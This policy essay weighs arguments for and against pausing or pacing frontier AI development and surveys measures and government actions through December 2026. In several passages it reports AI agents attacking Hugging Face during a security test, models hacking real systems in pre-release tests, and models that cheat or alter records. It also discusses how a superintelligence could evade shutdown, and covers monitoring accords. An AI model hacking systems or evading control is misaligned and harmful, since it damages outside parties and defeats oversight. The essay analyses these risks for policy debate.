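If AI halves the death rate in Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations raises the acceptable risk above 90%, the opposite of what one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. This happens because refusing AI in the model means refusing it forever, so every future generation loses the longer lives. A pause of a few years would deprive only a few generations. Jones's high figures are therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker argument against a temporary one.

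The largest estimates of the losses from caution all assume that AI would soon make people live much longer. That assumption is at least as speculative as many accounts of catastrophe. Nobody has reversed ageing in people, and Kelly's point that experiments on cells are slow applies to any attempt. Someone who dismisses extinction because it has no precedent should be equally sceptical that people will live for 1,400 years, which has no precedent either.

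### Rivals who carry on

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The most familiar is that less careful developers would carry on, perhaps in secret or in less cooperative countries. American politicians who raise this concern are usually thinking of China.

Slowing down could let a less careful rival build superintelligence first. Whether this defeats the case for slowing down depends on how much more dangerous the rival's system would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 90% chance of finishing first. Its system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's would have a 15% chance, so the overall risk is 6%. A pause lowers the risk from the careful developer's system to 4%, but it also lowers that developer's chance of finishing first to 70%, so the overall risk rises to 7.3%. If the rival's system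 had only a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same pause would reduce the overall risk from 5.2% to 4.9%.

China's unwillingness to stop therefore counts against caution only if Chinese developers would be considerably less careful, or if Chinese control of a safe superintelligence would be a disaster of a different sort. The second worry is reasonable, but it is about who holds power, and it does not apply if nobody can control the machine. Chinese leaders would lose everything in a global catastrophe too, so they have some reason to agree to limits. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

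Companies have also paused without such an agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some work on its models and delayed the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic temporarily paused some training. By November OpenAI again had one of the most capable models in the world. These pauses were short, so they are weak evidence of what a year-long pause would do, but they show that pausing doesn't always let a rival win.

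### Hardware that accumulates

Engineers might keep making better chips and algorithms during a pause on training. When the pause ended, developers could use all of these improvements at once, and AI would advance in one large jump. People would miss the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. Bostrom suggests that in an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run dangerous systems on ordinary home computers, which no government could police.

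If the computing power available for training kept growing fivefold a year during a two-year halt, the first model trained afterward could use 25 times as much computation as the last one before the halt, instead of reaching that level in two steps.

However, much of the growth in computing power comes from companies spending more, and they would have less reason to buy chips they could not use. Governments could also limit how much larger each new model is than the last after the pause. Even a sudden jump would not bring superintelligence earlier than it would have come without a pause, unless the pause itself sped up some of the work. Hardware accumulation is therefore a strong objection to stopping training for several years while leaving chips unrestricted, but a weak one to slowing the whole process down.

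### Power in fewer hands

Restrictions on who may build powerful AI could leave it to a few companies or governments. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing the result to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw could expose a huge number of computers to the same worm. If only a few firms have the most advanced models, only their employees can do safety research on them. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exception for national security would push the work into the military, where the public would know less about it. He also says that enforcing a worldwide pause might require a surveillance system that outlasts its purpose.

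Unrestricted AI development also concentrates power. Training the best models already costs more than most organisations can afford, and the winner of an unrestricted race might gain a decisive advantage. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) fears that a few people with a large computer will soon be able to do what once took thousands of experts. He is the chief scientist of OpenAI, one of the places where this is most likely to happen. A limit on every developer, including governments, does not favour anyone in the way that licensing only a few developers does. The concern that restrictions concentrate power is therefore more useful for choosing between them than for rejecting them all.

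A temporary restriction could also become permanent. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch. A permanent ban would forgo every benefit of superintelligence, and it might count as an existential catastrophe under the definition in his 2003 paper, since it could drastically limit what humanity ever achieves. But people can repeal a ban, unlike extinction, which is irreversible. American courts and officials, for example, eventually lifted many of the government's restrictions on encryption software because the software had too many good uses.

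### Defence against other people's AI

Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, criminals may build malicious agents, and engineered diseases may follow. He thinks people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protections. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that restricting AI would weaken defenders while determined attackers trained their own tools. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects most of their reasoning but opposes slowing defensive work even more strongly.

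This is a good argument, but it justifies less speed than it first appears to. Pachocki himself says there is a narrow window in which to use the best *available* models to protect critical systems. That is a reason to get existing models to hospitals and power companies quickly, and a pause in training wouldn't prevent that. Models used for defense also have to be trustworthy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a security test, and a more powerful model that behaved similarly would be another threat to defend against.

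Pachocki writes that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI sells the models that he says people will need, so his case for building them calls for some scepticism. But when he argues for slowing down, he goes against the company's immediate interests.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

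Other critics say that the warnings themselves do damage, even if no one acts on them. While politicians and journalists discuss extinction, they neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

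- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies direct public attention to future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The other premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

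Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either one. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about current problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They are not neutral, because one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in 2023, but readers can check their examples.

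Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe change what people worry about. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, concern about current problems remained high even after people had read dramatic warnings, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. This is good evidence against the simple claim that fear of catastrophe drives out concern about present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A parliament has limited time for debate and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect present harms even if the public did not.

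Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners for caution might do better to talk about present harms. Some measures, such as independent testing and accident reporting, would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

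### Do companies warn of danger to make money?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, distrusts people who invest heavily in AI and then warn that it could end the world. Such warnings might benefit a company by making its product sound powerful, by making the company look responsible, and by leading to expensive rules that smaller competitors cannot follow.

It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies promote fear of their products for profit, but tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of theirs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who complained to American regulators in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to profit from fear would have had little reason to prevent such reports.

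A commercial motive would not make the warnings false. Many people gave similar warnings when they had nothing to sell, including Good, whose paper appeared half a century before OpenAI existed. It is sensible to give less weight to statements that help a company and more to actions that go against its interests, such as delaying a product. By the same standard, people should discount companies' promises of cures and abundance, which account for most of the estimated loss from caution. They should also look closely at any regulation a company proposes, because even if the danger is real, the proposal may mainly protect the company's profits.

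### Resilience instead of restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case against restricting AI development. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect it to change society gradually because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question.

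Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Governments would fund research on risks, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders repair weak systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these measures because they would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like. They are more cautious about encouraging competition and openly available models, which would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

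Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in their 2026 paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main methods for building AI are widely known. They think restrictions could keep dangerous abilities out of general use for only a few months, unless governments adopted increasingly severe controls on research and publication. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have learned to use them well. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this adjustment was painful, that AI might again give attackers the advantage for a time, and that governments have invested far too little in resilience.

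The attack on Hugging Face happened after they wrote this, and it supports part of their view. Hugging Face contained the damage, as resilience is meant to ensure, and OpenAI paused afterwards, much as they would expect of a company after a failure. The engineering mistakes that made the attack possible could also be fixed with ordinary security measures.

Other parts of their view now look weaker. They argued that a system without common sense would fail at unimportant tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, so regulators should focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. But OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during a test, before any customer had used the research model behind most of the attack. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has disclosed that its models hacked real systems in pre-release tests. Rules about use would not have covered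 any of these incidents.

Resilience also requires that people survive the failure and can still respond. That condition holds for most cyberattacks and even most disasters, but not for a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that such a loss is unlikely, and that strong defences would make it even less likely. But their case against restraint then depends on a low estimate of the risk, and they reject estimates of that risk as a basis for policy.

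Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also makes caution look less costly. If businesses need years to make good use of the models they already have, most of the economic gains over the next few years would survive a slowdown in building new ones. And if restrictions delay dangerous abilities by only a few months, those months could still help a hospital that is repairing its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for one modest measure, testing before release, which they say could give defenders more time to prepare. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect. Models from three companies have broken into real systems during tests, which is a good reason for governments to reconsider whether rules about the use of AI are enough.

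## Which kinds of caution does the argument support?

Proposals for caution about AI range from paying for a few more researchers to sending people to prison. Most of them fall into six kinds, listed here from mild to severe:

1. Study the risk.
2. Pay for work on safety.
3. Test models before release.
4. Agree on danger signs in advance, and stop development if they appear.
5. Pace development, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up.
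6. Prohibit the development of superintelligence.

A severe measure must prevent more harm to outweigh its drawbacks, so it is justified only if the risk is higher. Justifying it also requires stronger assumptions about its effects. Someone who fully accepts the first four steps of the argument could still oppose a ban because she expects people to evade it.

### Research and testing

The hundred researchers Chalmers asked for are worth paying for unless one of the first four steps is almost certainly false. A large programme of safety work needs slightly more justification, namely a realistic chance of danger and some prospect of progress. Anthropic's success in reducing misconduct in older Claude models is evidence that progress is possible. The work would be useful even if machines never far exceeded human intelligence, because customers don't want agents that cheat or alter records.

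The case for testing models before release depends little on superintelligence, since present models can already break into other companies' computers. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for airliners and nuclear power stations. A neutral third party would have to approve it. A regulator can approve safety cases without building any AI, just as aviation authorities certify planes without making them, so testing within one country need not concentrate control of AI with the regulator.

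Testing a model at release may be too late, however, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal exercise. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a leading model and again when its own staff start using it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Lawmakers also have to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That rule would suit a model that could help someone release a plague next month, but it would be much less suited to a gradual loss of control, because a judge might never call that danger imminent.

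### Can people wait and step in later?

Many people think severe measures can wait because humanity will have later chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, which would leave many milestones at which people could reconsider. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was worried about existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

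Swoboda and colleagues turn these remarks into an argument. They say a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, let it get hold of weapons and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. Their reasoning is convincing if the first system people need to stop is already a superintelligence, but weaker if less capable systems misbehave first and give people a usable warning, as some did in 2026.

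The decision whether to build the machine is a better checkpoint, but it works only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt they would do either. New abilities in large models have often surprised their developers, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

The argument also assumes that people will stop the work if they have the opportunity. They will do so only if someone is watching for a particular sign and has the authority to stop the work when it appears. Anyone who relies on checkpoints should therefore support agreeing on danger signs in advance. Supporting this doesn't require much confidence in the first four steps today, but the signs must appear while there is still time to act on them.

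Some companies already have policies of this kind, but they judge for themselves whether they have reached the limit. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model crosses a threshold it calls "critical". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that several outside experts thought the attack on Hugging Face might have crossed it, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. Pachocki wants such policies to become "widely mandated safety bars" enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, which would take that judgment away from the companies.

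### Pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It says that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to create them. As Nolan points out, it does not ask any company to slow down yet, so a person can support it without believing that AI is already moving too fast.

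Two months later Amodei did call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he favours one now but saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. It was unclear then, he argues, what anyone would do with the extra time, because models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares trying to make those models safer by slowing down to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

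This is the argument from option value again, and what researchers have learned from misconduct by recent models supports it. But Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since researchers will always be able to learn more from next year's models than from this year's. He therefore needs a separate reason to act now, and he gives two. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. The second is that he thinks a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast may be wrong, but anyone can check it by late 2027.

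Pachocki argues that it is difficult to advance safety while holding back capabilities, because two of the most useful safety techniques, training models on human feedback and monitoring their written reasoning, were closely tied to general progress in AI. He therefore prefers to combine a coordinated slowdown with a greater effort to direct automated research towards safety. He also expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

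In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he instead wants a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for work on safety. He also wants regulators to block models above certain levels of ability unless their safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but does not say what the levels should be.

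Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. Mynavi News reports that the company moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that it will try a 14-day waiting period. These steps are a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But they provide only weeks, while Amodei's own argument is about what researchers could do with a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that its efforts to lead the industry encourage everyone else to race.

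### Prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The requirement for public support concerns consent rather than safety, so the ban could continue even after scientists had worked out how to build superintelligence safely.

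The first condition could be very hard to meet. Hubinger and LeCun disagree sharply about the danger, and a small group of dissenters might prevent consensus for decades. Carlsmith warns against such high standards because, while humanity waits, it faces other existential risks, including engineered plagues and nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence might reduce.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a worldwide halt because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it. As evidence that humanity could manage a halt, they cite the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. They would use the time to increase human intelligence until enhanced people could solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, partly because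 there would be few enhanced people and they would still think at the slow speed of biological brains. He doubts that a halt would last that long.

Their conclusion follows if catastrophe is nearly certain and today's researchers cannot prevent it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks safety research is making progress has much more reason to choose pacing.

People who deny step 2 still have reason to object to a ban on superintelligence, even though they think nobody can build one. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so an effective ban would also have to forbid some harmless and useful work. The penalties could also be severe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence.

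### What each measure needs

| Measure | Steps 1 and 2: machines match and exceed us | Steps 3 and 4: they gain power and do harm | Step 5: the measure is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the risk | Not almost certainly false | Not almost certainly false | Study might help |
| Funding safety work | Realistic at some date | A small but real chance | Researchers can make progress |
| Testing before release | Not needed | Models can do serious harm, as some already have | Tests find dangers that models don't hide |
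| Stopping at danger signs | Realistic, date unknown | A small but real chance | Signs appear in time, and someone enforces the stop |
| Pacing | Realistic within years | Perhaps 1% or more | The extra time lowers the risk enough, and rivals do not cancel the gain |
| Prohibition | Realistic within years | A high chance that research will not soon reduce | The ban binds nearly everyone and stops little else |

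The 1% figure for pacing comes from the earlier invented example, in which a year's delay did as much good as harm if the risk was 1% and the delay removed a tenth of it.

### Those who refuse to slow down

President Trump's main reason is the race with China. In September he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He seems to have meant that they must have some other motive, but that poorly explains why Anthropic delayed its own model.

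China's reaction was just as hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei has made this accusation easier by asking for both a joint slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued in 2025 that people make a technology safe by developing it in the open, and has since complained that frightening talk discourages the investment that would make AI safer. He has an obvious financial interest, since Nvidia sells most of the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. But his argument is a fair one against secrecy, and it also supports outside testing.

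LeCun objects that the warnings are premature. In 2024 he wrote that before worrying about how to control machines much smarter than people, we should have a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He compared the people who worry to someone demanding a way to control jet airliners in 1925. If he is right that today's methods will not lead to superintelligence, slowing work on them would do little to prevent extinction. But unlike engineers in 1925, who had no jet airliners to examine, researchers in 2026 can study agents that have broken into real companies.

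Musk agreed with Amodei about pacing but doubted that research itself would slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but it would not stop a model from escaping from a test or helping to build its own successor.

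### When restraint buys safety

The value of restraint depends on what rivals do. Carlsmith gives an example, with invented figures, of two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the first country has good reason to rush too, because its system would be safer and it would rather be in charge afterwards. But if the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the first country does better to hold back as well.

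Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side will cooperate if it believes the other will, so a government may cause its rival to defect by announcing that the rival will never cooperate.

The example also shows how bad losing would have to seem to a country before it preferred to race. Suppose a future it leads is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, a future led by its rival is worth v, and a shared future is worth the average of leading and losing, or (1 + v)/2. If the rival holds back, rushing has an expected value of 0.5 and holding back has one of 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Holding back is better if v is greater than about 0.11, so a government would choose to race only if it thought a world led by its rival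 was little or no better than human extinction.

Trump's remark about winning comes close to that view if he meant it literally, and so does Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. More likely, they do not believe in the risk of extinction. Carlsmith accepts that his example fails for a government that does not believe in this risk, because it would rush whatever its rival did. Better evidence of the danger might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than better wording would.

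Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its promise. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. According to The New Indian Express, AI poses a similar problem, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

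Chips are the easiest thing to control, since only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stopped and algorithms elsewhere kept improving at that rate, a secret project with 10% of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

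Another problem is that inspectors might leak secrets. To approve the next stage of development, they would have to see how a country's best systems work, and some inspectors might pass what they learn to a rival. Carlsmith has no complete solution. He thinks a broad coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

A delay of a few years may do a lot of good. Carlsmith estimates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on the weight given to future generations. He thinks this should be easy in the first years, while researchers are still solving the simpler problems. Later years would reduce the risk less, so he prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability to one long pause.

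Restraint by one developer reduces the danger less than restraint by several. A company with a lead over its rivals can use it to spend more time on safety, but only while the lead lasts. If the company stops competing altogether, its rivals still pose the danger, although its staff can publish safety research that helps everyone.

### What governments had done by December 2026

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That month the US government also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks. The government can therefore cut off access to a model quickly, even without a law written for that purpose.

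On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee the monitoring and the checks. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

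CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company later agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The accord goes further than testing before release because it covers training, but it does not limit how fast capabilities grow or set conditions under which a company would stop.

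The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Congress had not passed a law on the safety of leading AI models by early December. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced another, the FRONTIER Act, in the House. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, considers the act stronger than the draft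 Anthropic pitched to lawmakers. A power to halt deployment is closer to testing before release than to pacing, because it does not limit how fast a company's unreleased models improve.
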